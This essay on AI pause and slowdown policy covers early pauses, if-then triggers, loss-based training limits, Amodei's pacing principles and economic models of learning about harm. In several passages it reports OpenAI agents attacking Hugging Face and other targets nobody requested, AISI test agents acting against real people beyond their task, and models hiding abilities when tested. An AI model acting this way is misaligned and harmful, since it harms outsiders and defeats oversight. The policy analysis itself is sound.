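Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argued in 2026 for pausing as soon as possible. She thinks people who want to wait usually have some combination of four reasons. They want the most advanced AI possible to be available to help with safety research during the pause. They think there is a limited amount of "pausing credit", and an early pause would use up some of it. They worry that the public might turn against AI safety if a pause came and AI then seemed harmless. They also think today's models are not dangerous yet.

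Grace considers the opposite claims at least as likely. Governments can't stop AI exactly when they choose, and it would keep advancing while they tried. A first pause would make a second more likely, because governments would already have systems for pausing and people would no longer think it was impossible. The public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, and might become more active after seeing that institutions can control it. Some models may already be somewhat dangerous, and by the time anyone is confident that they are, it will be very late to start work on a pause.

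Some evidence from politics supports her second claim. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed to research on US presidents, which found that success in Congress tends to bring a president higher approval and more success later. If influence were a fixed stock, we would expect the reverse. But a president who gets a law passed can point to a visible achievement. Nobody would see a catastrophe that a pause prevented, and critics could point to the pause's drawbacks.

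People who replied to Grace compared this with the COVID-19 pandemic. One doubted that the world is as well prepared for a pandemic now as it was in 2020, despite the practice. This commenter assumed that before 2020 people broadly agreed that emergency measures could be necessary. Afterwards many judged the actual measures harshly, and opponents of the measures have had years to organise.

Other commenters drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic. They argued that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. They added that governments had learned useful things, for instance from Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the production of COVID-19 vaccines, and that people would probably accept restrictions sooner if the next virus were visibly deadlier. The first commenter agreed that the pandemic had brought scientific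 lessons but still had the personal impression that it had made public attitudes worse. An early AI pause could have similarly mixed results. It might leave inspectors and rules that make the next pause quicker to introduce, but also opponents better prepared to fight it.

Much would therefore depend on how well the first pause went. One commenter saw even odds that pausing early would make a later pause more likely, and worried that the first might let China catch up, or do so little to reduce immediate risk that industry could rightly criticise it. Another feared that the first pause would never end, because a regulator whose whole purpose is to prevent a technology has no reason to allow it, and thinks this happened with nuclear power.

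Holly Elmore of PauseAI US rejects saving political capital for a perfect moment. She expects support for her campaign to grow the longer people discuss it, and she thinks an alarming incident will lead to a pause mainly if people have already heard that a pause could prevent such incidents. Another participant in that discussion thought governments were very unlikely to pause before public concern rose sharply, which would probably happen near the critical period anyway. If so, campaigning now mostly prepares for a pause at about the time Shulman would want one. He would still object that campaigners could put their effort into more useful requests.

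Waiting could also make a pause harder to achieve. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that human-level AI would be extremely valuable economically, so more people would stand to lose from stopping it. Someone who replied to Grace added that advanced AI could flood the internet with persuasive articles against a pause. Shulman, however, expects a pause to become easier because the evidence of danger will be clearer. Opposition to a pause and evidence of danger may grow together, and nobody knows which will have the stronger effect.

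This year's events fit Shulman's prediction fairly well. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes researchers who sounded optimistic until the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The paper calls a pause or slowdown "pretty likely" after that and other incidents. The 2023 letter had not had that effect. But Sanders, Slotkin and Amodei still called for various restrictions three years later, so asking too early does not seem to have ruined the chance of asking again. We don't know whether an actual early pause would have ruined it, because no government imposed one.

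### The cost of false alarms

Campaigners who warn too early may lose credibility even if no pause follows. Bostrom lists this among the ways that pushing for a pause could backfire. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe happens, people may take the next warning less seriously. He also worries that a pause could come too early and seem pointless afterwards. A reader who replied to him conceded that this might have been true of a pause in 2023, but thought it unlikely for one in 2026.

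Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a similar worry. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. But he feared that campaigning for this might produce only a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. If people then decided that the campaigners had "cried wolf" and lifted the ban, AI could advance much faster than if nobody had paused. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

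Karnofsky cared as much about the design of a pause as about its timing. He thought a US moratorium on training more powerful models would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even before other countries joined. He would have opposed a poorly enforced pause by executive order that the next president was likely to reverse.

Scott Alexander gives the best-known answer to the charge of crying wolf in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. The doctor never made a false prediction, because he warned each time only that the next dose might be dangerous. Alexander thinks the same applies to people who want companies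 to test each larger AI model for dangerous abilities. The first few models will probably be safe, but it would still be reasonable to test the tenth.

The more confident a warning was, the more credibility its author should lose if it proves to be a false alarm. Suppose one person says that each new step carries a 2% risk of disaster, another says there is no risk, and you initially find them equally believable. After three safe steps, you should still give the first person a 48.5% chance of being right. If that person had put the risk at 90% each time, the chance would be about 0.1%. Campaigners who announce that disaster will come in a particular year therefore risk much more of their credibility than those who say there is a small but growing chance of it.

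Alexander thinks this defence works only when there is a good reason to expect the danger to rise, as with larger doses of a drug or more powerful AI. It does not protect someone who predicts before every election that the winner will become a dictator, because nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election. People also may not respond to false alarms as he argues they should. Alexander admits that he dismissed later warnings about Joe Biden's mental fitness because earlier ones had seemed wrong.

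### Whether waiting for the right moment requires a date

A legislator who wants to save a pause for the critical period has to recognise the period when it comes and be able to act before it is over, but she does not have to know in 2026 whether it will begin in 2028 or 2035. Shulman identifies the period by AI's ability to automate the research that improves AI, which people can observe without having predicted when it would happen.

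She also has to consider the chance that the later pause never happens, because nobody recognises the moment or governments act too slowly. Suppose only one pause is possible, and a late one would reduce the risk three times as much as an early one. If she is certain to get the early pause, waiting is better only if the late pause has more than a one-in-three chance of happening. This calculation doesn't include a date either. The case for waiting is even weaker if Grace is right that the first pause makes a second more likely.

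People who accepted Shulman's argument for waiting in 2023 could reach a different conclusion today by the same reasoning. METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is evidence that the critical period he described may be starting. If it is, his argument now supports pausing soon, at least if other countries would join or the United States has enough of a lead.

Governments would still need a rough forecast for an international agreement, because the agreement would take years to negotiate and the critical period might last only a few months. Shulman makes an exception for a binding agreement among the great powers, which allows them to start negotiating now.

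## The case for preparing now and acting on observed signs

A pause saved for the critical period achieves nothing if nobody has the legal power to impose it, or the evidence to justify it, when that period begins. Supporters of a third position want governments and companies to establish legal powers and ways to gather evidence now, and to restrict AI when tests or incidents show that it is becoming dangerous. Starting this work requires very little forecasting, because the same inspectors and legal powers would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2040.

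### How a trigger replaces a date

The most precise version of this position relies on triggers. A trigger is an observable result or event, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated restriction. A government or a group of companies first chooses something it can measure, such as how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, and decides what must happen if a model reaches a certain score. The developer might, for instance, have to hold the model back until its safeguards reliably block such help. Somebody also needs the authority and staff to enforce the rule. Testers then examine each new model to see whether it reaches that score. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called promises of this kind "if-then commitments".

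Policymakers can prepare to slow or pause AI without knowing when advanced AI will arrive, just as people can install a smoke detector without knowing when a fire will start. In both cases, the warning has to come while there is still time to act.

Deciding in advance how to respond to a warning sign helps because the people who could stop development have the most to lose from stopping just when the sign appears. A company that has trained the best model can easily persuade itself that an alarming test result was a fluke. Agreeing in advance also protects developers, since campaigners cannot lower the threshold each time a new model comes out.

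The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a small-scale example. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them. By 1 October it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. AISI chose this restriction only after the incident, so it had not set a trigger in advance. But its condition for ending the pause was specific enough for an outsider to check, unlike a commitment to pause for "as long as necessary".

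### From a measurement to a restriction

A proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist shows how a trigger might work for the most advanced models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

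L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.70 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

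Suppose, using invented figures, that the companies set the limit at a loss of 0.70 and their best model so far has a loss of 0.76. While training the next model, a company measures its loss on text the model has never seen. When the loss reaches 0.70, the company stops the run and an auditor repeats the measurement. The company may keep selling its existing models, but it may not train past the limit. Meanwhile, researchers work on the new monitoring method. Auditors test it on models made to misbehave in secret, and once it detects an agreed share of them, the companies may train down to the next limit.

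Nobody in this example has to predict when a model will reach 0.70, and such a prediction would probably have been wrong. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one. A pause scheduled from the older trend would come more than two years late, whereas the limit would take effect on time at either rate.

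However, the limit's usefulness depends on how loss is measured. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If a word carries a total surprise of 1.4, a model that treats it as one token has a loss of 1.4, while a model that treats it as two has an average loss of 0.7 per token. Anthropic's models would therefore look much closer to the limit if losses were compared without adjusting for this. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was not hard to make.

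A bigger problem is that loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could keep its loss at 0.70 and still make its model far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a full system for slowing AI would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as the basis for a limit.

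In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought that a company could easily worsen a model's loss on purpose while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. He also warned that research methods would keep improving under the limit, so anyone who stole them or later trained past the limit could advance very suddenly. Davidmanheim answered that loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone cannot be enough.

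### Radical optionality

A government can prepare without choosing a threshold yet. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, call for this on five assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will invent transformative AI in the next ten years or so.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance.
3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
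4. It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
5. Governments take a long time to build the capacity to govern well, so if they wait for the uncertainty to clear they may run out of time.

The first assumption is a forecast, but a legislator could accept it whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%. The argument depends most on the fifth, since a government that could build a competent regulator in a month would have no need to start early. MIRI would reject the second, but Winter and Bullock think that optimists and pessimists should both want the capacity, even if they would later use it differently.

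Winter and Bullock recommend that governments require companies to report on their most advanced models, protect employees who disclose dangers, and share information with close allies. Governments would also learn to test models before release and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Regulators would be able to update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute. This would have helped with the bill by Sanders and Casar, whose backers describe its threshold in two different ways. Winter and Bullock expect these measures to impose only negligible burdens on AI companies and taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

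Supporters of preparing now and acting on observed signs prefer this approach to immediate restrictions for two main reasons. Strict rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight. And a principle of caution is little help in deciding what to restrict, because people invoke it when they do not understand the risk.

Radical optionality does not bind anyone to act when a set condition is met. Governments would regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but someone would still have to decide when that had become clear. Winter and Bullock warn that a government that starts building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. A government that already has the capacity could also be too late if it waits for unmistakable risks before using it.

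Google DeepMind has applied similar reasoning to technical safety. In its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company was highly uncertain about when powerful AI would arrive but found it plausible by 2030. It concluded that developers should be able to put safety measures in place quickly if necessary, so it concentrated on measures that fit easily into how companies already train models. This is sensible if powerful AI may come soon, but it leaves less effort for ideas that would take ten years to mature and might work better.

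### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei supports a slowdown because of signs he has observed. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the extra time well. He compares studying the safety of those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Two developments changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about summer 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks safety research could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels.

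The essay sets out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

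On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this approach into five principles for legislation, most of which include a trigger. Stanton (2026) summarises them in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

| Principle | What the law would require | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks of a model and disclose serious incidents | Whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally |
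| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the government can block training, internal use or release | Testing for every frontier model, blocking if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access of an employee | All the time |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A new model may not help to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides so | When a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones |
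| Pacing the frontier | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | When a model reaches a capability threshold without matching progress in safety and security |

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that obey the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

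He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. This has the form of an if-then commitment but includes no measurement. Its condition is a change in the company's own beliefs, which outsiders can't test for.

Besides promising its 14-day wait, Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" for an industry whose leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

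### How much time the waits would gain

Häggström found the 14-day waits so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. His total of 84 days over six generations of models assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In practice researchers would keep working, with older models to help them, so the actual delay would be shorter.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay in pretraining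 would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland suspects that his model slightly underestimates this effect. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

The 14 days are about as weak a slowdown as Häggström thinks, but they are more useful as preparation. Lifland welcomes the chance to practise keeping a new model out of a company's own research, and a company that has learned to do this for two weeks could do it for six months. His colleague Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a six-month wait as one possible stopgap. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could extend the wait when it saw reason to, so the law would not have to set the right length in advance.

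### Whether the signs will appear

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* makes the best-known argument against relying on warning signs. It begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful even when people can already see the smoke, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes leaving socially acceptable.

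He argued that no event would do this for AGI, and that experts would keep disagreeing until the end. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

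Supporters of triggers can accept most of this history. A trigger is meant to supply the missing alarm by getting people to agree beforehand on what they will all treat as a reason to act. This year's incidents also had more effect than Yudkowsky's essay would lead us to expect, since OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training and Amodei began to call for a slowdown. But the halts lasted only weeks, and the same events left others unmoved.

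A good detector is also becoming harder to build, because the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR has had to add much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Results depend heavily on the kind of task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

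A trigger based on coding might therefore go off this year while one based on research judgement does not. Whoever writes the rule has to guess which ability will be dangerous. Pachocki admits that developers may not yet be testing for the capabilities he expects next. That is a good reason to include a general measure, such as loss, alongside specific tests.

Some signs exist for months before the public can see them. In early 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* called how much AI speeds up AI research probably the most important question, but doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see the answer. Anthropic has since let METR look inside the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the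 evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss began in February, and OpenAI published the figures in late November. A limit that depended on public information would have come nine months late. Triggers therefore need reporting rules or evaluators inside the companies, who can pass the evidence to a regulator without publishing it.

A model that recognises a test may hide its abilities, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them. A trigger that depends on bad behaviour in tests could therefore fail to go off. Loss is probably less vulnerable, because developers can measure it before they train the model to act as an assistant. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models, that several properties that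 let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The milestone in Pachocki's proposal may therefore be moving further away while models approach the limit.

### Whether anyone will believe them

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. Scientific American noted that this came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw such statements as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) notes that the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless. It adds that a pause would be convenient for a company already earning billions, because it would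 keep its revenue while its competitors stopped advancing.

These suspicions are reasonable, but they apply equally to reassuring statements, which also help to sell shares. An independent tester partly solves the problem, and agreeing on the trigger in advance solves more of it, because the company cannot choose afterwards which of its results to call alarming.

Without such an agreement, people can draw different conclusions from the same facts. Westover thinks the attack on Hugging Face and several embarrassing security failures already show that AI development should not continue at full speed. He would cut the computing power that companies spend on AI research, perhaps to zero, and seek an international ban. Amodei relied on the same attack when he argued for a slowdown without a halt. Someone who wants to wait for signs should be able to name one that has not yet appeared and would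 change their mind, or they may end up waiting indefinitely.

### Whether governments can react in time

Governments can act quickly when they already have the power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July (described in October by Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The restriction lasted 19 days. By contrast, California's SB 53 took about a year to come into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took well over a decade.

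The comparison supports preparing now, since most of the delay comes from creating a power and very little from using it. But the June action is a poor template for a trigger, because nobody had published which test result would lead to withdrawal or what condition would end it. Export controls also exist for another purpose, and withdrawing a model from customers does little about the danger from a model still inside the company. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

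Congress may not create that power soon. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to act, and Stanton reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that President Trump would veto anything the new Democratic Congress enacts, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override him is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate. If Cohen is right, new federal powers may have to wait for the next president in January 2029. On the invented timeline, there is a 25% chance that advanced AI will have arrived by then.

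Even governments that have prepared are struggling to keep up. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially now that some risks appear during development, before release. It aims to help the industry develop technical standards and does not seek to impose requirements. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects that fear will eventually lead governments to slow AI down. He argues that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out how to do it by then.

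In Westover's analogy, a driver who can see exactly where a cliff edge is should still brake before she gets near it, because her brakes may be weaker than she expects. He applies this to a trigger under which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Even if the auditors judged correctly, thieves could steal the methods behind a model that its developer never deployed.

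Policymakers can partly allow for delays by setting the trigger earlier. If a restriction takes a year to bring in, the warning sign must appear more than a year before the danger. The faster AI is improving, the weaker the model that sets off the trigger must be compared with a dangerous one. A trigger set that early will go off more often for AI that would have been harmless, which makes it more like the immediate restriction it was meant to replace.

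Relying on triggers works less well for international agreements. Westover doubts that countries could coordinate at the last minute, and thinks a promise to stop later is hard to believe. A company or country that makes a real sacrifice today gives others better evidence that it is serious. Governments that rely on triggers would have to negotiate the treaty and set up its inspections beforehand, leaving only the restriction for later.

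### Whether preparation is enough if AI comes early

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated the main objection to this position while describing his own work. In *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025), he wrote that he had so far recommended only "no regret" measures, which would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. His examples were independent testing organisations, government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at AI companies. But he worried that powerful systems might arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and wrote that his measures would "almost certainly not" be sufficient in that case.

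People might regret the stronger measures he considered if advanced AI turned out to be far away. Extreme security would make employees miserable, and they might abandon the precautions after a few years. Dramatic public demonstrations of misuse could make people less willing to listen later if the danger did not materialise, and might inspire someone to misuse AI. Compulsory outside testing before release would be "extremely costly", because it would slow development and could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill.

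Winter and Bullock include both voluntary and compulsory government testing among the measures they expect to place almost no burden on companies. Clark thought compulsory testing made sense mainly for someone who expected AI soon. They cannot both be right about the burden, and much depends on whether the tests can delay a release. Handing over a model for examination is a small burden, but a company could lose its lead if the government can block the model while testers argue over the results.

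Twenty months after Clark wrote this, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory testing with the power to block. A legislator can adopt inexpensive preparations without a forecast. But before taking measures she might regret, she needs at least a rough idea of how likely advanced AI is to arrive before those preparations have had time to work.

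## The case for learning before restricting

The stronger measures that Clark hesitated over would be serious mistakes if advanced AI turned out to be far away. People who want to learn before restricting AI think the same is true of most restrictions. They argue that if nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive or what they will be like, nobody knows what to restrict. They therefore want governments to find out what harm AI actually does before limiting it.

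### What early rules get wrong

Some harms appear only when people use a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable models. A regulator relying on those tests would have approved them. Better tests might have caught the problem, since researchers did find it, but nobody can write a test for every way people will use a model.

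Legislators who act early may also regulate the wrong thing. Several governments use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models to regulate. Developers have since found that models perform better with more computing power to produce each answer, so a model below the training threshold can now be more capable than legislators expected.

Delay does harm too. Bostrom measured that harm in lives, and smaller harms are easier to document. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage inventors. One study of medical implants found that patenting fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. Safer implants may be worth the loss of some patents, but legislators should take that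 loss into account.

### Using AI in order to learn about it

The economist Joshua Gans built a simple model of the argument about learning from use in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). A planner decides how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period. AI is harmful with probability μ, and if it is, full use also does damage d, which is greater than b. Partial use reduces the benefit and the damage in proportion. The planner values the second period at δ times the first.

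The important assumption is that, if AI is harmful, the planner's chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of full use that she allows, so she learns nothing if nobody uses AI and is certain to learn the truth if everybody does.

Suppose people can stop using AI once they know it is harmful. Full use in the first period then has an expected value of

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the gamble in the first period. The last term is the second period, when the planner keeps AI only if it has proved harmless. Full use is worthwhile if

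μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus.

With invented values of b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could never learn anything would allow AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%. A planner who can learn from allowing AI, and can reverse the decision, should allow it up to a 39% chance of harm. If the chance is 30%, this second planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second.

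The case for fast adoption weakens if people can't stop using the technology, because the planner can't undo the use she allowed before learning of the harm. It also weakens if she can learn about harm without any use, which Gans calls "lab learning". The table shows the best level of use in the first period with the same invented values, assuming lab tests would expose half of all harmful systems.

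| How the planner learns | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't | Full use | None | None |
| From use, reversible | Full use | Full use | Full use |
| From use, irreversible | 69% of full use | 45% of full use | None |
| From lab tests, reversible | Full use | None yet | None yet |
| From lab tests, irreversible | None yet | None yet | None yet |

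At a 27% chance of harm, a planner who could not learn would allow no AI, but one who can learn only from use should allow some, even though she can never withdraw it. At 20%, irreversibility instead makes her more cautious than she would be if she could learn nothing.

Gans wrote mainly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can respond to after they happen. If the damage were 100 times the benefit instead of four times, the highest acceptable chance of harm would fall from 39% to about 2%, even if use were reversible. His planner also always survives to the second period, whereas extinction would leave nobody to use what had been learned.

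He presents the model as a reply to the 2023 open letter, which he describes as a call to pause the adoption of AI. The letter asked developers to stop *training* systems more powerful than GPT-4. During such a pause, people would have kept using existing models, and regulators could have kept learning from them. His argument is therefore stronger against limits on use than against a pause in training, because the only models a training pause would have stopped people learning about were ones that did not yet exist.

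### Waiting while the evidence comes in

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how many sectors have adopted the new technology, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

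If the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at μ₀, and a possible disaster arrives at a rate of λ a year, then after t quiet years the chance has fallen to

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming and an expected wait of 20 years if it is, so λ is 0.05. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. They also assume that half of the sectors could not switch back and that the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector.

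If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower full adoption partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay matters less. The first sectors should still adopt sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18 on Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, because the new technology starts level with the old one and its advantage grows faster.

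These figures are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values. They don't recommend a general halt. Companies would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so governments could tax its use or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk was low enough.

### Why the two models disagree

The two models differ mainly in how people learn. In Gans's model they learn by using AI, so caution keeps them ignorant, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's they learn by waiting, so the only downside of caution is delay. Whether harm can be undone also matters, but the models differ less on this. If nobody could reverse adoption, an optimistic planner in Gans's model would also slow down. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn, which might justify experiments in a few sectors.

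Neither assumption about learning fits AI perfectly. The warm chatbots support Gans, but this year's most alarming incidents, including the one at AISI, happened during testing. AISI's test still affected outsiders, which shows that testing a very capable agent can carry some of the risks of using it.

AI deployments also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A hospital can switch off a scheduling assistant in an afternoon. A school may find it much harder to give up chatbots once teachers and pupils have built their work around them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A legislator could reasonably apply Gans's argument to the hospital's assistant and Acemoglu and Lensman's to the release of weights.

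### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge described this trade-off for technology in general in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but people know too little about its effects to justify steering it. By the time they understand the harm, the technology is so established that control is "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. With cars, for example, a city could easily have been planned differently in 1900, but few people then could have predicted the smog and traffic of 1960.

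Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried most that control gets harder as a technology spreads, whereas the evidence dilemma comes more from speed. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month while major laws usually take years, so evidence about one generation of models may be out of date by the time a legislature acts on it. Developers also keep much of the evidence to themselves.

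Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could later correct, rather than rely on better predictions, and to keep several technical options open so that society never depended on just one. This advice supports learning first only while mistakes can still be corrected. It would also support restricting a technology that was about to become impossible to withdraw.

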